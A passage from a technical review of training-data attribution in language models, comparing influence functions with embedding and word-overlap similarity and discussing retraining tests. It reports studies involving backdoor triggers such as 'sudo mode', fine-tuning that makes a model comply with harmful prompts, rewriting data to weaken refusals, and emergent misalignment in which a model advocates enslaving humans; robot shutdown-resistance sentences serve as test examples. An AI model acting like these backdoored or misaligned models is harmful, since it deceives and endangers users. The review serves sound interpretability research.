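| Word overlap | BM25, Jaccard similarity, TF-IDF |

They fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, separately on five kinds of data: general instructions, maths, code, reading comprehension and factual questions. For each of the 35 resulting models, they scored 1,000 random documents.

Rank correlations between gradient and embedding methods were negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict another's rankings. For each query, they drew 2,000 pairs of documents and fitted a small classifier to predict which document one method ranked higher, using the difference between the two documents' scores under the other method. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods belonged to the same family. Between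 families, it exceeded 65 per cent only for word overlap and external embeddings. The pattern was similar across the seven models.

This makes it unlikely that gradient scores on these models merely reproduce embedding similarity. It does not show that gradient scores estimate influence better, because the researchers did not retrain any models without the chosen documents. Two gradient methods, LESS-style gradients and influence functions, also sometimes disagreed with each other. On general instructions, the choices of one predicted the choices of the other only 56 per cent of the time.

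Schoenegger and Roth measured word overlap by listing each text's BM25 scores against all the other documents and comparing these lists, rather than using the BM25 score between query and document directly. Two texts could therefore match because both resembled the same other texts, so the word-overlap results need careful interpretation.

To find out why the methods agreed, the researchers read the five nearest documents to a query under each of four methods: BM25, plain gradients, RepSim and an external embedding model. They examined 60 cases, choosing the queries on which two methods agreed most and least. In maths and code, methods tended to agree on documents with a similar structure, such as a solution divided into steps. In reading comprehension and factual questions, they tended to agree on documents with the same type of question or category of answer. Many of BM25's matches appeared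 to result from repeated instructions and descriptions of an imaginary user.

In one maths case, the documents nearest by gradient broke the problem into subproblems, as the query did, while those nearest by RepSim did not. On general instructions, gradients, RepSim and the external model all sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff. These texts have different topics, but both teach the assistant how to respond in a special situation. This hints that similar behaviour can matter even when the subjects differ, though 60 deliberately extreme cases can't show how common this is.

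### Different rankings with similar effects

Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues made an earlier comparison in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021). They fine-tuned BERT on sentiment analysis and natural language inference, then compared rankings based on similarity between the classifier's own hidden states with rankings from influence functions and related methods. The two kinds of ranking were only modestly correlated, but the study found that rankings can differ and still identify examples that matter.

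For each of 50 test texts, they then removed the 500 highest-ranked training examples and retrained. In sentiment analysis, the probability of the originally predicted label fell by an average of 0.54 with the best similarity measure and 0.53 with influence functions, compared with 0.02 for random removal. In natural language inference, it fell more with influence functions (0.41) than with the best similarity measure (0.31). But when they removed only 50 examples in that task, the best similarity measure produced a larger fall than any gradient method (0.11 against 0.07).

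Yu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that simple similarity baselines match influence functions on text classification. This fairly summarizes the removal results, with the exception just described. But Pezeshkpour and colleagues caution that similarity is not guaranteed to reflect influence. A two-label classifier probably has many interchangeable training examples of each label, so removing quite different sets of examples could weaken the same prediction.

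Schoenegger and Roth suggest another explanation. Methods might disagree about the full ranking but agree about which of two documents matters more, which could be enough to produce similar results in practice. However, pairwise agreement over random pairs is Kendall's $\tau$ on a different scale, so it can't be high when $\tau$ is near zero.

Their classifier can hide this because it can reverse a method's order for any query. If influence functions ranked documents in exactly the opposite order to gradient similarity, $\tau$ would be −1, but the classifier could still predict every pair correctly. Its expected accuracy is roughly $(1+|\tau|)/2$, so 75 per cent corresponds to a $\tau$ of either 0.5 or −0.5. Schoenegger and Roth report high predictability but negligible rank correlation between gradient similarity and influence functions. One likely reason is that the two methods ranked documents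 similarly for some queries and in opposite orders for others. That difference is crucial for a causal claim because reversing the order turns documents that support an answer into documents that oppose it.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used each sentiment training text as its own query. Similarity by distance always ranked that text first, but influence functions did so for only 0.01 per cent of queries, because the same few examples with large gradients topped the list every time. Scaling the curvature-corrected gradients to length one raised the figure to 96 per cent. A poor match between influence and embeddings may therefore come from unscaled gradients.

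Another of their tests shows why an external embedding model can't replace RepSim. Using the word-overlap shortcut that Han and colleagues had studied, they measured how much each method's top training examples shared it. The average overlap between premise and hypothesis was 0.56 for RepSim's hidden-state similarity and 0.55 for scaled gradients. Sentence-BERT, an untuned external model, reached only 0.38 to 0.39, no better than random examples (0.40), because it had no access to the shortcut the classifier had learned.

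### RepSim against influence functions

Li and colleagues make the strongest claim for similarity. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models and compared RepSim with plain gradient similarity and two approximations of influence functions. The table gives the share of queries whose highest-ranked training example was of the expected kind.

| Expected kind of example | Llama 2, best gradient method | Llama 2, RepSim | Mistral, best gradient method | Mistral, RepSim |
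|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer (20 among 250 examples) | 7% | 98% | 21% | 96% |
| Same emotion | 33% | 89% | 44% | 92% |
| Same grammatical transformation | 39% | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| Same type of calculation | 99% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Same hidden trigger (five triggers) | 43% | 100% | 20% | 96% |

The harmful answers are the most convincing case because the researchers showed that these examples changed the models. Llama 2 complied with 0.5 per cent of harmful test prompts after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and with 90 per cent after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples. For an answer about insider trading, one influence function returned an example about recycling paper, the other influence function and plain gradient similarity returned an explanation of linear regression, and RepSim returned instructions for identity theft.

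Even here, RepSim's match could be partly superficial, since both harmful prompts begin "Give step-by-step instructions". RepSim was less successful at finding the rest of the group. With Mistral, its top 20 included only 16 per cent of the 20 harmful examples, compared with 11 per cent for the best gradient method.

The other tests assume that the most influential examples belong to the same class as the query, although examples from other classes might matter and some from the same class might be redundant. This assumption favours similarity measures. Li and colleagues also did not include a word search, which would presumably have found the hidden triggers easily because they were fixed phrases such as "sudo mode". They also left out gradients scaled to length one, which had made a large difference in the tests on BERT.

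They did run a training check, fine-tuning models only on the examples each method selected for the test items. On emotions and grammar, RepSim's selections produced more accurate models than the influence functions' selections did, while on calculations all methods did about equally well. This is good evidence that RepSim chooses useful training material for these tasks, but it doesn't show that the original model's answer depended on that material. Testing that would require removing the material from the full dataset and retraining.

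### Embeddings also respond to shared words

An embedding baseline can reintroduce the problem it is supposed to control for. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, researchers tested embeddings on triplets consisting of an original sentence $a$, a paraphrase $p$, and a distractor $d$ that shares many words with the original but differs in meaning. An embedding passes if

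$$\text{dist}(a,p) < \min\{\text{dist}(a,d),\ \text{dist}(p,d)\}$$

It fails if the original or its paraphrase lies at least as close to the distractor as the two lie to each other.

Dedicated embedding models passed almost every time when the distractor named a different person or place. They are known to be weaker on attributes and relations, such as the difference between "a red car beside a blue house" and "a blue car beside a red house". Language models not trained as embedding models did worse on changed names when their embeddings came from the last token alone instead of an average over all tokens. This matters for RepSim, which uses the last token.

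The same bias affects tools built on embeddings. BERTScore rates a summary by comparing its word embeddings with those of a reference text. The researchers asked a language model to write texts that had a lot of shared wording but were not summaries. BERTScore rated these at least as highly as the genuine summary in 64 per cent of cases.

An older study, *What Are You Token About?* (Ram, Bezalel and colleagues, 2022), suggests why a search model retains lexical information. It converted the embeddings of a BERT-based search model back into scores for individual words. Training the model to search by meaning made the words that a question shared with the passage answering it more prominent. The proportion of these shared words among the 20 highest-scoring rose from 16 to 63 per cent for question embeddings and from 8 to 53 per cent for passage embeddings. The model also added related words,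 such as "justices" and "nine" for a question about how many judges serve on the Supreme Court.

This fits Schoenegger and Roth's finding that the only families with appreciable agreement were word overlap and external embeddings. Before using an embedding to measure meaning, a researcher should test it on the four texts from the paraphrase control. It should place "The machine begged them to leave its power running" closer to "I do not want to be switched off" than it places the sentence about switching off a radio. If it doesn't, a match between influence and embedding similarity could still come from shared words.

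### An embedding trained on retraining results

Embedding similarity can also be turned into an estimate of influence. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, built AirRep from GTE-Small, a 30-million-parameter embedding model. They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter language model 10,000 times, each time on a different subset of 1,000 examples, and recorded its loss on held-out texts. They trained AirRep to predict which of two subsets had led to the lower loss on a given text.

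When AirRep combines the similarities between a text and the examples in a subset, it gives more weight to examples with larger scores, because the researchers observed that each test text depends on only a few training examples.

Sun and colleagues evaluated AirRep with the kind of test Park and colleagues had proposed, which measures how well scores predict the losses of models trained on random subsets. Averaged over four datasets, the rank correlation was 0.26 for AirRep, 0.18 for LoGra (an influence function with compressed gradients scaled to length one), 0.10 for TF-IDF, 0.08 for the original GTE-Small and 0.04 for hidden-state similarity. Adapting the GTE-Small embedding raised its correlation from 0.08 to 0.20, and the weighting raised it further to 0.26.

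They also repeated the same-class test, with revealing results on two of the datasets: FLAN, a collection of language tasks, and SafeRLHF, which contains answers labelled safe or unsafe.

| Method | Top example has the same task, FLAN | Correlation with retraining, FLAN | Top example has the same safety label, SafeRLHF | Correlation with retraining, SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small | 51% | 0.01 | 91% | 0.27 |
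| LoGra | 85% | 0.20 | 83% | 0.27 |
| AirRep | 86% | 0.21 | 87% | 0.46 |

On SafeRLHF, GTE-Small was the best at finding examples with the same label but no better than LoGra at predicting the results of retraining. Finding examples with the same label, which is Li and colleagues' main test, is therefore a poor substitute for measuring influence. Word overlap did nearly as well as LoGra on this dataset, with a correlation of 0.25, so beating a baseline on one dataset may be weak evidence that a method will beat it on another.

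On FLAN, ordinary embedding similarity was almost useless for predicting the results of retraining. AirRep improved greatly at finding examples of the same task, although its training used no task labels. It seems to have learned from the losses alone that examples of the same task help one another. But a task can combine a procedure, a format and fixed wording, and Sun and colleagues did not reword the examples to separate these.

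AirRep also has an advantage in the main test because the researchers trained it to predict the same sort of outcome. It learned only from the smaller model, yet it did about as well as the best gradient methods on language models of up to 7 billion parameters. All of these models belong to the same family, and the experiments cover only fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether such an embedding could trace a pretrained model's answer through billions of documents.

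### What agreement and disagreement can establish

Researchers should compare influence rankings with both word-search and embedding rankings, because embeddings alone can't distinguish a shared theme from shared vocabulary. The interpretation of the top-attributed documents depends on whether they also rank highly in one of these comparisons, both or neither.

| | BM25 finds the same documents | BM25 does not find them |
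|---|---|---|
| Embedding search finds the same documents | Shared words may explain the ranking. | The ranking follows topic or meaning, but similarity alone could have produced it. |
| Embedding search does not find them | Names, fixed phrases or a template may explain the ranking. | The documents may share a procedure or disposition, or the ranking may be noise. |

Agreement between influence scores and embedding similarity does not refute a causal claim. If a model learns mainly from texts that resemble its output in meaning, a perfect influence score would agree with a good embedding. Agreement shows only that the relevance of the top-ranked documents is not evidence of causation.

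When influence scores and embedding similarity rank documents differently, the influence scores reflect something other than similarity, but that could be error. In the BERT experiments, examples with large gradients made influence rankings differ from similarity rankings without improving them. The disagreement is informative if the documents that only the influence score ranks highly turn out to change the model's behaviour.

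A partial rank correlation that controls for embedding similarity would over-correct if the model learned from shared meaning. This control makes more sense when researchers claim that influence depends on something beyond topic, such as a procedure or an attitude.

A direct test is to compare documents that an embedding model places equally close to the query but that teach different lessons. For example, one story might show a robot pleading to stay on, while a matched decoy shows it calmly accepting being switched off. If the first story has much more influence, topic similarity can't explain the difference.

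## Removing the attributed data and retraining

Paraphrases, masks and embedding comparisons show what an influence score responds to, but not whether the attributed documents affected the model. Retraining the model without those documents tests this directly. If the behaviour weakens, and doesn't weaken when a comparable set of other documents is removed instead, the attributed documents helped to produce it. This is the strongest test available because it doesn't rely on an approximation of the curvature or a reader's judgement of relevance.

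As the robot story showed, retraining doesn't by itself separate the influence of wording from the influence of meaning. The conclusions a researcher can draw from the test depend on which documents they remove.

### What a retraining test needs

Sindlinger and colleagues designed their experiments to isolate a property in the training data, confirm that the model learned it there, and only then check whether influence scores point to those documents.

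Isolating a property requires dividing the training data into documents that have it and documents that don't. This is easy for "contains a reflexive pronoun" and much harder for "expresses a wish to survive". The property should also depend on particular documents, because if a model can work it out by combining other things it has learned, no deletion will remove it completely.

To confirm where the model learned the property, researchers need to train two models, one on all the data and one without the isolated documents. If both do equally well, there is no reason to expect influence scores to be higher for those documents.

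The queries come in pairs that differ only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and the ungrammatical "The boy hurt herself". Writing $s^{+}$ for the correct sentence and $s^{-}$ for the incorrect one, the contrast score of a training document $z$ is

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^{+}) - I(z, s^{-})$$

Suppose "The boy hurt his knee" has an influence of 6 on the correct sentence and 5.5 on the incorrect one, while "The king blamed himself" has influences of 3 and 1. An ordinary influence ranking puts the knee sentence first. The contrast score, which is the difference between the two influences, is 0.5 for the knee sentence and 2 for the king sentence, so ranking by contrast puts the king sentence first.

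The contrast score also partly controls for lexical overlap. The two queries differ by only one word, so most of the score a document gets from containing "the boy hurt" cancels out, but the effect of matching "himself" remains.

An open-ended answer has no ready-made counterpart, but a researcher could write one. For example, they could pair "I do not want to be switched off" with "I do not mind being switched off". This should remove most of the credit the robot story gets for first-person speech and for the phrase "switched off".

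### Grammar and facts in models trained twice

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of English text. For each of four grammatical phenomena, they removed the sentences that contained it and trained a second model on the rest. They tested both models on 1,000 sentence pairs per phenomenon, or 100 for negative polarity items, which are words like "anymore" that normally need a negation or a question nearby.

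The table gives the results for 5.6 billion tokens. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gave the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Precision at 10 is the share of the ten sentences with the highest contrast scores that contain the phenomenon. The researchers calculated this precision only for pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

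| Phenomenon | Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | Precision at 10, K-FAC | Precision at 10, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% | Lower than K-FAC |
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Lower than K-FAC |
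| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% | About the same |

K-FAC did best of the three influence methods on all four phenomena. Plain gradient similarity was usually the weakest, though it beat TrackStar on questions (37 per cent against 15).

BM25's perfect result on reflexives follows almost entirely from how the researchers built the test. They identified reflexive sentences by matching the pronouns, and the two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun. After the subtraction, BM25's ranking depends on that pronoun alone, and every sentence that contains "himself" counts as a hit. The result is therefore little evidence of which sentences taught the model the grammar.

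The researchers used an automatic parser for quantifiers and questions, and the isolation was less complete. In hand-checked samples, the question filter caught only 62 per cent of the relevant sentences, and only 62 per cent of what it caught was relevant. Leftover examples may partly explain why accuracy on "there" sentences barely fell, although these sentences are also easy to learn.

Facts were even harder to isolate. The researchers used a benchmark of 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and counted a fact as learned only if the right answer was the most probable in three different phrasings. They considered only facts whose two names occurred together in at least ten training sentences. They removed those sentences and, for less common names, every other sentence that mentioned either name.

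For a model trained on Wikipedia, this left 3,221 facts, of which the full model knew 20.5 per cent and the filtered model 17.3 per cent. For the main corpus, the figures were 18.8 and 15.1 per cent of 601 facts. Precision at 10 was at most 26 per cent on Wikipedia and 35 per cent on the main corpus. BM25 did worse here, but the contrast score puts it at a disadvantage, because subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" cancels "Paris", and BM25 can then no longer distinguish a sentence about both places from one that mentions only France.

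The small drop in accuracy is the net result of many changes in both directions. On Wikipedia, the filtered model lost 261 facts that the full model knew, but gained 158 that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to competition between answers. Without sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model is less likely to choose "Warsaw" over "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

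Chance may also explain some of the 261 lost facts. Two models trained on differently shuffled data will disagree on some questions even if the removed sentences had no effect, and here the researchers shuffled the data separately for each model. This problem affects the whole method. At 68 million tokens, the filtered model did slightly better than the full one on reflexives, losing 276 pairs and gaining 312, yet the researchers still treat those 276 pairs as depending on the removed sentences.

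The researchers trained each model with only one random seed, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. They did repeat the analysis with stricter definitions of what a model had learned. Precision was nearly always higher for queries that depended on the removed data than for the others, but the gap was small for reflexives and questions.

### The other sentences at the top

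Most of the highly ranked grammar sentences that lacked the phenomenon were still related to it. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Partial matches for polarity items contained a negation without a polarity item, or a polarity item without a negation.

Even among the sentences that did contain the phenomenon, the scores seem to favour those that share particular words with the query. In the largest model, 96 per cent of the retrieved reflexive sentences had the same pronoun as the query, and 79 per cent of the retrieved polarity sentences had the same polarity item. The contrast score itself favours the same pronoun, because a sentence with "herself" supports the incorrect query, which also contains "herself". This preference can't explain the figure for polarity items, since "anymore" occurs in both sentences of its pair.

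For reflexives and polarity items, ranking by the contrast found far more relevant sentences than ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone, which is how researchers usually compile lists of top-attributed documents.

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues sorted K-FAC's top ten sentences from the Wikipedia model by which of the fact's two names they contained. Only 19 per cent contained both, and 66 per cent contained just one, such as Paris without France.

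Twenty-two per cent of the top sentences, some of them also in these groups, had no finite verb. Most were fragments containing a correct name, such as the datelines mentioned earlier, and the researchers blame this on scaling gradients to length one. As an idealised example, suppose each token adds a gradient of length one, at right angles to all the others, and the query gradient, also of length one, points equally towards "Paris" and "France".

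| Text | Tokens | Length of gradient | Score before scaling | Score after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with both "Paris" and "France" | 25 | 5 | 1.41 | 0.28 |
| Dateline with only "Paris" | 4 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Before scaling, the full sentence scores twice as high as the dateline. Scaling divides the sentence's score by five and the dateline's by two, so the dateline then scores higher. Scaling therefore solves the problem of very large gradients, but it also penalises a relevant sentence for every unrelated word in it.

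The scores could be right despite their low precision, since a model may well learn to answer "Paris" partly from sentences that mention only Paris. The retraining showed that the removed sentences mattered, particularly for grammar, but not whether the other highly ranked sentences did. Testing that would require removing the highly ranked sentences that lack the property and training again.

### Removing influential sentences that lack the construction

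In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, researchers did this for 15 grammatical phenomena. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, varying only the random starting parameters. For each phenomenon, they scored every training sentence by its influence on this loss:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \log p(s^{+}) - \log p(s^{-})$$

$m$ is the margin by which the model favours the correct sentence, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 when the model gives both sentences the same probability and about 0.02 when the margin is 4. The scores therefore depend mostly on pairs for which the model does not strongly favour the correct sentence.

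The researchers then used hand-written filters to set aside the direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the construction. They took the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, as the indirect evidence. They retrained each model without this indirect evidence, using the same starting parameters and data order, and tested it on sentence pairs not used for the scoring.

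For comparison, they also retrained after removing either 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency or the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked closest to the vocabulary of the queries. The table shows average accuracy over the five models for some of the phenomena.

| Phenomenon | All data | Without random sentences | Without BM25's choices | Without indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
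| Verb agrees with regular and irregular plurals | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| "This sketch", not "this sketches" | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Reflexive after a subject with a relative clause | 59.1% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| "Only Bill would ever complain", not "Even Bill would ever complain" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized", not "It's herself who criticized Karen" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

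Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did, for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence cut accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's cut it by 0.3, so the removed sentences' general usefulness for grammar can't explain the difference.

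A model that had only forgotten a rule should score about 50 per cent, so a score of 6 per cent means the model now systematically favours the wrong sentence. The test sentences all come from a few templates, and the researchers acknowledge that, for poorly learned phenomena, the deletion may only have changed which of the templates' word sequences the model prefers.

For five phenomena, they also removed 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, which did less harm each time than removing the indirect evidence. But they drew the direct sentences at random and chose the indirect ones for their high influence. That difference in selection could explain the result, so the comparison doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more in general.

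### Whether that influence went beyond shared words

The BM25 comparison is the most relevant result for lexical overlap, and it suggests that influence goes beyond shared words. Removing the sentences that shared the most words with the query hardly changed accuracy in most cases, while removing sentences with about half as much overlap, measured by average BM25 score, changed it a lot. The indirect evidence overlapped with the queries only 1.15 to 1.33 times as much as random sentences did.

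To see what the influential sentences did share with the queries, the researchers broke each filter into conditions and counted how many of its structural conditions a sentence met. For the reflexive phenomenon in the table, the structural conditions are that the verb has a subject and that the subject contains a relative clause. Across the 11 phenomena where they could make this comparison, the indirect evidence met 1.3 to 62 times as many of these conditions as random sentences, with a median of 4.7. One influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has no relative clause, but its reflexive, like those in the queries, must agree with the main noun rather than the nearest one.

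That sentence does contain "themselves", however, as do some of the queries. BM25 could easily overlook such a match because the researchers pooled the words of hundreds of queries into one search. Any shared word raised a sentence's score, including incidental nouns like "couch" and "patients", and the word that decides between the correct and the incorrect sentence was only one among many. A more demanding control would have removed sentences that contain the deciding words but lack the relevant structure.

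Some of the structural conditions also only check for particular words. The condition for the phenomenon with "only" is that the sentence contains "only", and the condition for agreement between determiners and nouns is that it contains "this", "that", "these" or "those". Greater structural similarity in these cases doesn't establish that the influence was independent of wording.

The filters also let through some sentences that a linguist would call direct evidence. "It is not positioned to compete with those products" shows ordinary determiner-noun agreement, and it passed only because "products" was not on the filter's noun list. Learning from "those products" that "this sketches" is wrong does require generalising from one noun to another, but this is a modest kind of abstraction, since the determiners stay the same and the nouns change.

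The experiment is good evidence that influence scores can find sentences that matter to a model and that a word search would miss. Its models were much smaller than the smallest one in Grosse and colleagues' study, where word overlap dominated the top results. The choice of query may explain part of the difference, because a loss averaged over hundreds of sentence pairs depends much less on the wording of any one sentence than the loss on a single completion does.

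### When deletion does little but rewriting does a lot

Deletion was much less effective in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, which studied the fine-tuning of four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The paper traced abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. It used EK-FAC to select the 2.5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples predicted to encourage abstention most and the 2.5 per cent predicted to discourage it most.

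They then retrained with these examples deleted or given double weight. An influence score predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, so it should work well for these interventions. But the effects were unstable, often no better than those of random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

The results changed when the researchers kept the instructions and rewrote the responses to the selected examples. The models abstained more when the new responses declined to answer and less when they answered directly. Both effects were clearly larger than those of rewriting random examples, and they lasted longer in training.

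The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo2-7B. The table gives the model's scores on two safety tests, where higher means safer. "Selected" examples are those predicted, from their influence, to encourage refusal most.

| Change to the fine-tuning data | WildGuard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.937 | 0.841 |
| Delete selected examples | 0.947 | 0.825 |
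| Delete random examples | 0.921 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight of selected examples | 0.924 | 0.816 |
| Double the weight of random examples | 0.935 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite selected examples to discourage refusal | 0.514 | 0.416 |
| Rewrite random examples to discourage refusal | 0.677 | 0.631 |

Deleting the selected examples should have made the model less safe, but it raised the WildGuard score slightly. Giving them more weight should have made the model safer, but both scores fell. Only rewriting had a large effect, and the effect was larger for the selected examples than for random ones. But on another test, DAN, rewriting random examples did more damage (0.520 against 0.567 for the selected examples).

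Rewriting the selected examples to encourage refusal also lowered the model's score on XSTest from 0.516 to 0.252. XSTest checks that a model doesn't refuse harmless requests.

The attribution scores identified instructions that matter for the behaviour, since the same kind of rewriting worked better for those instructions than for others. But the result doesn't support the usual reading of a top-attributed example, that the model behaves as it does because the example was in the data. If that were so, deleting a large group of such examples should have weakened the behaviour. The researchers also say that rewriting does not test the score's prediction, because a new response has a different gradient.

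Shared words may also have contributed to the selection. The model answer for the question about artificial intelligence begins "I cannot provide a", as does a highly ranked example's response declining to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. To avoid depending on one stock phrase, the researchers rewrote responses using many differently worded templates. They also found that the selected examples tended to involve unanswerable questions, judging by the model's internal activations. They didn't compare the selection with a word search in the main experiments, so it is hard to say how much of the selection came from phrasing.

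Both studies removed about 2.5 per cent of the data, so it is unclear why deletion worked for grammar and failed here. One likely reason is that the grammar models were trained from scratch, while the fine-tuned models may have already learned to decline questions during pretraining. Other fine-tuning examples could also have made up for the missing ones.

### The effect of a single passage

Most of these experiments removed thousands of texts at once, whereas an influence score is an estimate for one document. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single passage. They trained 32 GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens, four for each of eight random seeds. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 text rows in the batch for three of the four models. The new row contained a 194-token passage about a real person for one model,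 a similar passage about an invented person for another, and random characters for the third. The fourth model saw the original data.

Within each seed, all four models were identical up to that step and the rest of training was fully reproducible, so any later difference came from the replaced row. Fifty steps later, a model that had seen one of the fluent passages predicted that passage better than a model that had seen the other. The gain was about 4 per cent in probability per token, and it appeared for both passages in all eight seeds. By the end of training, the difference was no longer detectable for either passage.

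Measured by distance between parameters, the models that saw a replaced row ended up 44 per cent as far from their unaltered counterparts as models with different seeds were from one another. The distance was nearly the same for fluent passages and random characters, so a large change in parameters is weak evidence of what a model learned from a document.

Speck and Shepard also show that an unsuitable baseline can mislead. At the end of training, some models differed significantly from their unaltered counterparts even on a passage they had never seen, because replacing any row makes training drift. Comparing two models that had each seen a different passage removed this effect. Random deletions provide the same control in the larger experiments.

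The study tested one pair of passages at one point early in training, so a text that appears later or more often may well have a lasting effect. But it suggests that the true effect of one ordinary document on a finished model may be too small to measure, which would make it difficult to check a single influence score by retraining.

### What retraining cannot settle

Removing documents in groups gives a measurable effect but leaves it unclear how to divide that effect among the documents. Garima and colleagues pointed out that near-copies can matter together even if deleting any one of them changes almost nothing. Influence scores are additive by construction, so they can't represent this redundancy.

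The effect of removing sentences doesn't grow in proportion to the number removed. Removing the 20,000 most influential indirect sentences lowered accuracy on determiner-noun agreement by 5.4 points more than removing random ones, and with 60,000 the difference was 8.6 points. Some flattening is expected because the later sentences had lower scores, but a result at one group size doesn't show how much any single sentence contributed.

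Random variation limits how small an effect a test can detect. Across the five models in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, accuracy on the reflexive phenomenon had a standard deviation of 8 points before any data was removed. A 25-point drop is large relative to that variation, but a 3-point drop from a single pair of runs, as in Sindlinger and colleagues' results on facts, could easily be noise. Using the same starting parameters and data order for both models reduces this noise, and repeating the comparison with several seeds shows how much remains.

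Each repeated run requires more compute. Training the grammar study's 275 models took about 5,700 hours on H100 chips, while computing the influence scores took 190 hours on a less powerful chip. One run of Speck and Shepard's model took 9.8 hours. The 8-billion-parameter model that Chang and colleagues studied has about 64 times as many parameters, and one pass over its training data covers about 64 times as many tokens. If compute grows in proportion to both, a single run would take over 4,000 times as long, or about four and a half years on the same hardware. Most researchers could not carry out a 32-run design even at that size, and frontier models are larger.

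Researchers therefore run these tests on small models, which is a particular problem for claims about abstraction. If large models draw on more abstract relations than small ones, abstract influence should be hardest to find in small models, so a negative result there would not rule it out in large ones. A positive result, like the one for grammar, shows that abstract influence can occur in small models, but not how much of a large model's behaviour depends on it.

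## Tracing broad dispositions such as emergent misalignment

A disposition has no fixed wording, unlike a grammar rule or a fact. A flattering model might praise a bad poem in one answer and agree with a false medical claim in the next.

Much of the recent work concerns emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it then produced text advocating the enslavement of humans and malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Later experiments produced the same effect with subtly harmful medical, legal and financial advice. Even when the bad examples and the bad behaviour have quite different vocabularies, the influence between them is not necessarily abstract, because shared words can still determine which documents rank as most influential.

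### The trouble with scoring one answer

The obvious query for tracing a disposition is an answer that shows it, but most of the words in such an answer are about its subject. If a misaligned model invites tyrants to an imaginary dinner party, the query gradient reflects the guests and the food as well as the malice, so harmless documents about dinner can score highly.

Averaging the gradients of many answers reduces this problem. Suppose the gradient of each answer has a part of length 1 that reflects malice and always points the same way, and a part of length 5 that reflects the subject and points in a random direction. In the average of 100 answers, the malice part still has length 1, but the subject parts mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 5/√100, or 0.5.

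Averaging gradients over the answers keeps whatever they all share, which may be that they are all advice or open with the same polite phrase. Subtracting the gradients of harmless answers to the same questions would remove much of this, just as Sindlinger and colleagues' contrast score cancels the words common to two sentences.

### Replacing the answer with a direction

Concept Influence, the method that Kowal and colleagues introduced in February 2026, instead uses a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil". The dot product of $v$ with the activation at layer $\ell$ measures how strongly the model represents the trait while processing a text $x$. Concept Influence puts this number where the log-probability of the answer would normally go:

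$$f_v(x) = v \cdot a_\ell(x;\theta), \qquad I_v(z_m) = \nabla f_v(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\bigl(-\nabla L(z_m,\theta)\bigr)$$

A high score means that training on document $z_m$ should strengthen the trait's activation on $x$, whether or not it makes the wording of $x$ more likely.

The formula reduces the effect of lexical overlap but does not eliminate it. Layers above $\ell$ cannot affect the activation at $\ell$, so they drop out of the score. Kowal and colleagues used layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, which excludes the upper layers and the extra score from identical next tokens at the output layer. But $x$ is still a particular text, usually one of the model's own answers. Only the output side of each token pair depends on the trait. The input activations in the remaining layers still come from the words of $x$, so a document with the same words can match them.

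Kowal and colleagues also show how cheaper methods follow from this formula if one ignores the curvature and makes further approximations. One of these, projection difference, is

$$v \cdot \bigl[a(x_m, y_m) - a(x_m, y'_m)\bigr]$$

where $x_m$ is a training prompt, $y_m$ the response in the training data and $y'_m$ the response the model would have given anyway. Because both responses answer the same prompt, the subtraction should cancel some of the prompt's subject matter. An even simpler method, the vector filter, leaves out the second term. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference and about 1,170 with Concept Influence.

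### Four sets of bad examples

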